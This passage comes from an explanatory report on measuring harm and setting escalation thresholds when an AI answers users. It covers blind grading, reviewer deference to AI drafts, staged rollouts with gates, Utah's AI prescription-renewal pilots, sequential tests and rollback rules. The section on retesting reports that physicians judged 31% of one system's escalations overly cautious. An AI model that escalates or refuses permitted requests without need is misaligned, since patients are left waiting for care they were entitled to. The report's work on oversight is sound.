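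Common outcomes are much easier to measure. A trial needs about 1,400 queries in each group, or six weeks of band C, to tell a 70% resolution rate from a 65% one. The same trial would also provide plenty of data on waiting and staff time. The best plan is probably to estimate harm from graded drafts and use a short randomised trial for these outcomes.

### Substitutes for harm

Operators can also shorten a trial by measuring something more common than harm. Suppose near misses, such as errors that a user notices before acting on them, are ten times as common as harmful answers. Telling a 3% near-miss rate from a 2% rate then takes about 3,800 queries in each group, or just under four months of band C queries.

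Comparing near-miss rates works only if near misses lead to harm equally often on both routes. Suppose the system has near misses in 2% of cases and staff in 3%, so the system looks safer. If 15% of the system's near misses lead to harm but only about 7% of the staff's do, the harm rates are about 0.3% and 0.2%, and the system is more dangerous. This could happen if people tend to make obvious slips while the system makes plausible mistakes. The operator should check a sample of near misses on each route for how serious they could have been.

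Safety alerts can be an even weaker sign of harm. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study, 8% of participants triggered at least one automated alert, but clinicians found none who met the threshold for a phone call. The study excluded higher-risk users, and the developers had made the alerts deliberately sensitive. An operator could double the number of alerts by changing a setting, without putting anyone in more danger.

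Severity ratings use more of the information in each answer than a simple label of harmful or harmless. But an average rating can hide the worst cases. Suppose a new threshold improves 100 answers from 1 to 0 on a severity scale of 0 to 4 and worsens ten from 0 to 4. The total falls by 60 points, and the average falls with it, though ten more answers are severely harmful. The operator should report the number of answers at each severity level.

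Accuracy and satisfaction are poor measures of harm on their own. In the radiology tests described above, safety did not improve in step with accuracy. At Alibaba, customers rated chats the agent finished alone 0.86 points lower than similar chats with workers, but were no more likely to come back. The researchers suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated. Neither figure measures harm from the agent's answers.

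### Blind review

A reviewer who has seen the system's draft tends to agree with it, even when it is wrong. This makes staff approvals unreliable as safety labels, although they cost nothing extra.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. After a run of correct suggestions, 12 of 40 were wrong, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary work.

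Suppose 2% of band D drafts are harmful, and the staff who review them approve every harmless draft but catch only a third of the harmful ones, much like the physicians in the study of AI-drafted patient messages. They would approve 99.3% of the drafts, so the harm rate would appear to be 0.7%. An operator with a threshold of 1% would then automate band D, although its true harm rate is twice the threshold.

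*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the non-profit Noora Health that flags possible emergencies among messages that nurses answer. The paper explains why the researchers didn't rely on the nurses' live corrections. After the system launched in June 2026, it flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages, and nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. In a separate test with independent labels from clinicians, 38% of the flags were false.

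Deference to the system may explain part of that gap, but the test messages also seem to have been harder than ordinary ones. The system flagged about 45% of them, compared with 18.7% of messages in live use. Jagga and colleagues treat the nurses' corrections as a noisy signal because nurses work under time pressure, and they plan to check how accurate the corrections are.

The independent labels came from two clinicians who judged the same 769 messages separately. They agreed on 83%, and the senior clinician's label settled the rest. An operator can grade answers the same way. Each expert should first list what a safe answer must contain, having seen only the query, and then grade the system's and the staff's answers in random order, without knowing who wrote which.

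AI answers often have a recognisable style, so hiding their source from evaluators takes some work. Brodeur and colleagues cut AMIE's and the doctors' lists of diagnoses to the same length, since AMIE's were usually longer, and used a language model to put both sets of treatment plans into one format. They checked 270 of the results for changes in meaning. When asked to guess the source, the evaluators were right 59% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%). Random guessing would give 50%, so the method hid the source reasonably well.

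### When randomising is ethical

Randomising queries is easiest to justify when nobody knows which route is better for the user. In band C, the system's harm rate is 0.3% and the staff's is 0.2%, but waiting for staff may add 0.05 percentage points or more, so an operator could reasonably be unsure before the trial which route is safer. In band D, the system is ten times as likely to do harm as the staff, so random assignment would expose people to a risk the operator already knows about. Randomising band A would also be hard to defend, because the staff are more likely to do harm than the system.

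A trial also exposes fewer people to risk than raising the threshold for everybody. Compared with escalating all of band C, the three-year trial would cause about 39 more harmful answers, and automating the whole band for the same period would cause about 78 more, leaving aside harm from waiting. Changing the threshold for all users is therefore the riskier option, even for an operator who objects to randomising.

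Users should know that an AI may answer them, and they should have an easy way to reach a person. That is probably enough for questions about opening hours or film recommendations. For medical advice, the operator should also seek consent and independent ethical review. Patients in the AMIE study gave written consent, and the invitation told them that taking part would not affect their care. The researchers also paused after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working.

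The study excluded patients with known pregnancies and those seeking help with mental health. Two people with excluded conditions still started conversations, because the reason recorded for their appointment wasn't what they wanted to discuss. An operator should therefore keep checking for protected topics after assigning a query to a group, and send any query that raises one to a person, regardless of its group. Those queries should still count in the results of the group they started in.

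## Staged rollouts and the gates between stages

Once experiments have suggested a threshold, the operator can put it into use through a staged rollout, which lets the system answer more queries on its own at each step. Before each step is a gate, a condition set in advance that the system must meet to move on.

Most rollouts have three stages. In the first, a person reviews every answer before the user gets it. In the second, the system sends its answers immediately and a person reviews all of them soon afterwards. In the third, people check only a sample.

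In the first stage, unlike in shadow mode, users receive the system's answers, but the system sends none of them on its own. In the second stage it does, and a person reviews the answers afterward, which protects users only if the review comes in time to undo a mistake. If a physician finds a wrong 90-day prescription after two days, the patient can stop taking the tablets. If somebody asked about chest pain, a review the next morning is too late. An operator should therefore keep urgent topics in the first stage or leave them to people.

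### Three things to widen

An operator can raise the threshold, give the system a larger share of users, or let it handle more topics. These changes carry different risks. The table shows the first two changes for the invented service.

| Setting | Autonomous answers a month | Expected harmful answers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Bands A and B, 10% of users | 550 | 0.16 |
| Bands A to C, 10% of users | 750 | 0.76 |
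| Bands A and B, all users | 5,500 | 1.55 |
| Bands A to C, all users | 7,500 | 7.55 |

Going from 10% of users to all of them multiplies both columns by ten, and the harm rate stays the same as long as the operator chose the first users at random. Raising the threshold adds only 36% more answers but almost five times as much harm, because the added answers are more dangerous. The effect of adding a topic is the hardest to predict, since results from the old topics may not apply to the new one at all.

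If an operator changes all three at once and harm goes up, it won't know which change to reverse. It is better to test a higher threshold on a small share of users first. Volunteers are a poor choice because they may be healthier or more careful than later users.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A Utah program temporarily suspends particular rules so that companies can test AI products. In its best-known pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system questions the patient about side effects, other medicines and new illnesses, then either recommends a renewal or escalates the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

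The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision after the prescription has gone there. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

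The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no passing thresholds. For a sister pilot in which another company, Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a physician agreement rate above 98% over the first 250 requests and above 99% over the next 1,000.

The system went live in January 2026. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

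The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician still reviewed every refill. That is a fair answer for phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when a prescription can reach the pharmacy before a physician has seen it. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

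The state has also tightened the first gate. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the Office still has to approve the move. This is a clear improvement, because the old total would average little more than one prescription for each of the roughly 190 drugs on the list, and common blood-pressure tablets could fill most of it.

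Seven months after the pilot began, it was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase. The agreement runs until October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision from the state.

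### What the agreement figures measure

The state published results from the first five months in May. They contain four percentages that are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it measures | Out of every 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | Requests for which the system recommended a renewal | 72 |
| 91% | Recommended renewals that the first physician approved | About 66 of the 72 |
| 97% | Recommended renewals that the first or second physician approved | About 70 of the 72 |
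| 69% | Escalations that the physician considered justified | About 19 of the 28 |

In the other 9% of recommended renewals, the first physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed these cases and approved about two-thirds of them, bringing the total approved to 97%.

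The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the other 91%, they would probably have questioned some of those too. The 91% is therefore the better estimate of how often one physician agrees with a recommended renewal. When escalations are included, the first physician agreed with the system on about 85% of all requests.

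The choice of figure could decide whether a system passes. Doctronic would fail a 95% gate on the first figure and pass it on the second. It would fail Legion's 98% gate on either. Whoever sets a gate has to specify who reviews the cases, which cases count, and what happens when reviewers disagree.

None of these figures measures how often renewals caused harm. A physician may request a blood test without having found that the renewal would hurt anyone, or approve a renewal after overlooking a problem. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found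 weaknesses, though the Office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

Doctronic's own physicians supplied the agreement figures. The state has started an independent review, which matters because the company benefits from high agreement.

### A stricter gate for new prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its system can diagnose acne and start a treatment. The state limits the system to treating adults with mild acne, using creams and gels such as tretinoin and clindamycin. The system must escalate or turn away patients who are pregnant, have severe acne, or meet any of the other fixed exclusions, which the state calls hard stops.

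The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy puts pilots of this kind through three stages. In the first, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the pharmacy gets it. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians and no missed hard stops across "hundreds of cases". In the second stage, physicians review its prescriptions weekly. In the third, they audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

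If a severe adverse event occurs, the system immediately goes back to full physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. Combining an agreement rate with these absolute conditions makes sense, because a 95% average allows five disagreements in every 100 cases, whether they are minor or dangerous.

### What a gate catches

Even if a stage ends without a harmful event, the true harm rate could still be well above zero, by the 3/*n* rule. For each stage size, the table gives the 95% upper bound on that rate and the chance of seeing no harmful events if the true rate were 1% or 0.1%.

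| Cases with no harmful event | 95% upper bound | Chance of no event at a true rate of 1% | Chance of no event at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Below 0.01% | 37% |

A gate of 250 cases will usually catch a fault that harms one patient in 50, but will usually miss one that harms one in 1,000, which would harm about 100 patients over 100,000 renewals. Small gates can find broken software, bad instructions and common clinical mistakes, but they can't show that serious harm is rare.

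Whether a system passes an agreement gate also depends a lot on chance. To exceed 98% agreement over 250 requests, Legion's system can have at most four disagreements. A system that physicians disagree with 3% of the time would pass this gate about 13% of the time, and a system they disagree with 1% of the time would fail it about 11% of the time. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass a gate of 95% over 100 cases about 6% of the time.

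These calculations assume that reviewers catch every harmful draft. If they catch only a third, as in the study of physicians answering patient messages, the bound after 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to about 3.6%. The operator can measure the reviewers' catch rate during the first stage by planting drafts with known errors.

Even careful reviewers can repeat the system's mistakes if they rely on the information it collected. The Utah physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered, so if the AI missed a new kidney disease, the physician could miss it too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a pharmacy's dispensing record, which the system uses, often lacks laboratory values, recent diagnoses and hospital notes. The Office decided not to require access to full records, partly because many patients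 have no regular doctor and because pharmacists and telehealth services often renew prescriptions without them. Those are reasonable grounds for not requiring access, but they don't make agreement between the physician and the system better evidence of safety. A stronger gate would have a second reviewer check a random sample of approvals against the full record.

Gates can also be too strict. If a system's true rate of harmful events is an acceptable 0.1%, a stage of 1,000 cases has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A rule that ends the rollout after one event of any kind would stop most good systems. An operator would do better to reserve that rule for severe harm and set a numerical limit for minor harms.

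The sampled checks in the last stage can easily miss a small number of harmful renewals. Suppose the system sends 1,000 renewals a month and ten are harmful. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample about 65%. To notice a problem of that size, the operator needs several months of samples or has to check risky cases more often than safe ones.

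### Why repeated looks mislead

Reviewed answers arrive every day during a stage. Checking the results often and advancing as soon as they look good makes an unsafe system more likely to pass, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose a system may advance once the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is below 1%. This takes 299 reviewed answers if none are harmful, 473 if one is, 628 if two are, 773 if three are and 913 if four are. An operator who planned to check only once, at any one of these points, would pass a system with a true harm rate of exactly 1% at most 5% of the time. An operator who checks at all five points and advances the system the first time it passes would let the same system through about 12% of the time. With unlimited checks, the system would almost certainly pass eventually.

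The simplest remedy is to set the number of looks in advance and apply the Bonferroni correction, as with several thresholds. With five looks, the system must then give 459 answers without harm to pass at the first opportunity.

A sequential test lets the operator check the results after every answer. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares how likely the results so far would be under two harm rates. Suppose the operator considers 1% unsafe and hopes that the true rate is about 0.2%. The test tracks the likelihood of the results at 0.2% divided by their likelihood at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. A harmless answer is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. A harmful answer is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.002/0.01,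 or 0.2.

The system passes when the ratio reaches 20. If the true harm rate is 1% or more, each new answer leaves the ratio the same or lower on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it.

With no harmful answers, the system passes after 373 reviews, compared with 299 for a single planned look. The extra 74 are needed because the operator can look at the results at any time. Each harmful answer adds about 200 more reviews. The operator has to choose both harm rates before the stage begins, because choosing them afterwards would be another way of picking the most flattering result.

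### Two ramp-up algorithms

Software companies have automated much of this process for new features. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework…* (2019), Zhao, Liu and Deb propose a system with two parts. One continuously monitors important measurements, using a variant of Wald's test, and stops the rollout and alerts the developers if the new feature makes any of them worse. The other decides when to give the feature to more users.

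A staged rollout can follow one of three schedules. A time-based schedule moves to the next stage after a fixed period. A power-based schedule moves on once enough users have tried the feature for a test to have a good chance of detecting a decline of a given size. A risk-based schedule uses Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier expectations with new data, to estimate the risk of going further.

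A time-based schedule is a poor choice for a service that can harm people, because a quiet week may contain too few answers to detect a problem. The power-based schedule corrects this, but it can be very slow when harm is rare. Detecting a rise in the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 7,800 answers in each group, by the formula for randomised trials given earlier. If the invented service gave 10% of its users the 75% setting, it would send them 750 autonomous answers a month, so this stage would last more than ten months. The framework suits crashes and failed purchases, which are common enough to measure quickly. For rare harms, it works best for detecting sudden failures.

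*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes an algorithm that chooses how many users get the new version at each stage of a rollout. The operator sets a budget for the total loss, and the algorithm makes each stage as large as possible while keeping the chance of using up the remaining budget low. After each stage, it updates its estimate of the risk and calculates the size of the next one. The calculation needs only averages and variances, so it doesn't require long simulations of rare events.

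The main advantage of a staged rollout for setting an escalation threshold is that greater uncertainty makes the stages smaller, so a service with little data has to start slowly even if its observed harm rate is low.

### One stage in numbers

A simplified version of this method counts harmful answers. Suppose the invented service wants to start answering band C queries on its own. It has reviewed 1,000 unsent drafts from that band and found three harmful ones. It will accept at most five harmful answers during the rollout and wants no more than a 5% chance of exceeding that limit in the next stage.

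The operator can send about 530 answers before the chance of more than five harmful ones reaches 5%. The Bayesian calculation behind this limit starts by treating every harm rate as equally plausible, weights each one by how well it fits the drafts, and then averages over the rates. If the operator treated the observed rate of 0.3% as exact, the limit would be about 870, but three harmful drafts are also compatible with a higher rate. Band C gets 2,000 queries a month, so the first stage can cover about a quarter of them for a month.

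Suppose experts then review all 530. The size of the next stage depends on how many harmful answers they find.

| Harmful answers in the first stage | Budget left | Size of the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | About 810 |
| 1 | 4 | About 515 |
| 2 | 3 | About 310 |
| 3 | 2 | About 165 |

Each harmful answer shrinks the next stage because it uses up some of the budget and raises the estimated harm rate. If there are no harmful answers, the next stage is about 1.5 times as large as the first, but if there are three, the rollout nearly stops without anyone having to intervene.

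The 5% applies to each stage, so over ten stages the chance of exceeding the budget at some point could be much higher. To keep it at 5% for the whole rollout, the operator has to divide the allowance between the stages, which makes each stage smaller. Even a good system eventually uses up the budget. At the true rate of 0.3%, band C produces six harmful answers a month, so automating the whole band would exceed the total budget of five within a month. The operator needs a separate limit for permanent use, because the rollout budget only limits the harm done while the operator is learning the rate of harmful answers.

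The method assumes harmful answers are independent. If one faulty document could produce 50 of them in a day, a stage of 530 could exceed the budget tenfold. The operator should spread a stage over time so that reviewers can find a shared fault before it reaches most users.

### Harms that appear late

Some harms take weeks to appear. A patient on a diuretic may feel well while her potassium slowly falls, and neither the system nor a physician reading the conversation will detect it. If the operator counts her as a success after a week, the gate will be too easy to pass.

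Suppose a stage of 530 answers ends with no reported harm, but only 30% of harms would have come to light by then. The stage then gives about as much evidence as 160 answers with complete follow-up, and the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 1.9% instead of 0.6%. The operator has to estimate the 30% from past cases, and for a new kind of service that estimate may be little better than a guess. It is safer to count an answer only after its waiting period has passed.

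Utah's memorandum proposes waiting periods of this kind for some of Doctronic's drugs. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would start with a 30-day supply and would have to see a physician and have their kidney function checked at about day 90. Long-term users of prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the Office wants a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90. It also proposes that Doctronic escalate the request if a patient on a blood thinner shows any sign of bleeding.

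These visits would protect patients and could also supply the missing evidence. A gate for blood thinners could require 250 completed day-90 visits instead of 250 prescriptions. Doctronic must already report any adverse outcome it learns of, but it may never hear about a patient who goes to a hospital. Scheduled follow-up would catch more of these cases, but the patients who miss their appointments may be the ones who are ill, so someone has to contact them.

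### When to pull back

Before launch, an operator should write its rules for pulling back the rollout, while nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. The rules should name the person who can stop the system without asking permission, and should match the response to the problem.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| One severe harm, or a missed question on a protected topic | Return the topic to full review at once, and the whole system if the cause is unknown |
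| A sequential test shows that harm is above the limit | Go back to the last threshold that passed its gate |
| Several harmful answers share a cause | Stop every answer that used the same document or instruction |
| Reviewers fall behind | Pause any widening until they have caught up |

Wald's test, run in reverse, can provide the second trigger. A harmful answer now multiplies the ratio by 5, and a harmless one reduces it by about 0.8%. An operator who pulls back when the ratio reaches 20 would do so after two harmful answers among the first 29, or three among the first 230. If the true harm rate is 0.2% or less, the chance of ever pulling back unnecessarily is at most 5%.

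This alarm responds slowly after a long good period. Suppose the service has sent 5,000 answers and ten were harmful, as expected at 0.2%. The ratio is now so small that it would take at least 17 more harmful answers in a row to bring it up to 20. The usual solution, a cumulative sum chart, never lets the ratio fall below 1, so earlier good answers can't delay the detection of a new fault this way. The 5% guarantee no longer holds, because any service that runs long enough will eventually have a false alarm. The operator instead sets the trigger according to how often it can tolerate one.

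Reducing autonomy also requires enough staff to handle the extra queries. At 75% autonomy, the invented service's staff handle 2,500 queries a month. They would have to handle 4,500 at 55% autonomy and 10,000 under full review, four times their usual load. An operator that has cut its staff to match the higher autonomy rate may be unable to reduce autonomy safely. It should keep enough trained people on call to return to at least the previous stage, and decide in advance which queries it would stop accepting if it had to return to full review.

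An operator who has pulled a system back should find the cause, correct it, and repeat the stage with new cases, rather than restore the system just because a few weeks have passed without problems.

### Repeating stages after a change

The evidence from a stage, like a risk certificate, applies only to the version of the system that produced it. TechTarget cites a warning about "scope creep" from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford. Once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at first.

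Doctronic's results show how easily this could happen. Physicians considered 31% of the system's escalations overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. According to TechTarget, the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't in a hurry to reduce it. Tuning would raise the threshold, and the renewals approved so far provide little evidence about the requests it would add. Those would come from the 28% that the system now escalates, about 70 in every 250. Even if physicians found that none of those 70 would have led to harm, the upper bound on that group's rate of harm would be about 4%.

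Frequent updates can also make a gate meaningless. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update its clinical guidelines and safety settings regularly, and plans to use clinical outcomes in training the AI. Suppose a company runs ten versions of its system during a 250-case stage, each handling 25 cases. With no harmful events, the bound for the final version alone is 11%, compared with 1.2% when all 250 cases are pooled. An operator should freeze the system during a stage, or count only the cases since the last change.

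The amount of retesting should depend on the change. Correcting the Sunday opening hours in a reference document requires only a quick check of the affected answers. A new model, a rewritten set of instructions, a different risk score or a higher threshold requires a replay on stored queries with fresh labels, then a restart from the first stage. If an outside company supplies the model, the contract should require notice of any update, because otherwise the operator may not know that its evidence no longer applies.

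The users can change even if the system doesn't, and a shift in the mix of queries is much easier to detect than a change in the harm rate. If band D grew from 15% to 20% of the invented service's 10,000 monthly queries, the operator would see it within a month, because chance alone rarely moves the share by more than about 0.7 percentage points. But monitoring the bands works only if the score reflects the new risk, which it didn't in the earlier example of a recalled drug. The operator also has to watch for new subjects and follow outside events such as recalls and changes in medical guidelines.

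When a new subject appears, the operator can escalate it by a fixed rule and start it at the first stage while the rest of the service continues. Because Utah has separate gates for different groups of medications, a problem with blood thinners could likewise send that group back to full review without interrupting renewals of allergy tablets.
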